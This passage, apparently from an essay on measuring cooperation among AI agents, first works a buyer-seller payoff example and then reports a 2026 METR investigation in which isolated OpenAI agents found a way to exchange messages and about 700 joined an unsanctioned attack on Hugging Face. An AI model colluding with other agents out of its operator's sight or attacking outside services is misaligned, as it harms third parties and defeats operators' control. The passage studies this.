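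Cooperation is 40 when measured against no deal, and conflict is 10 when measured against the midpoint. These figures match the earlier split of the payoffs into common and opposed parts. The buyer's extra 10 dollars should not count as further cooperation if the seller's agent gave way only under pressure. If the talks fail because both agents hold out for a better price, cooperation falls to zero, and each client is 20 dollars worse off than at the midpoint. The pair's region therefore includes both societies and competitors.

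The choice of whose goals to use as the standard matters even more when agents work together against their operator. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 of them joined an unsanctioned attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. The agents cooperated extensively toward the aim they shared, but their actions were harmful when judged by their operator's purpose.
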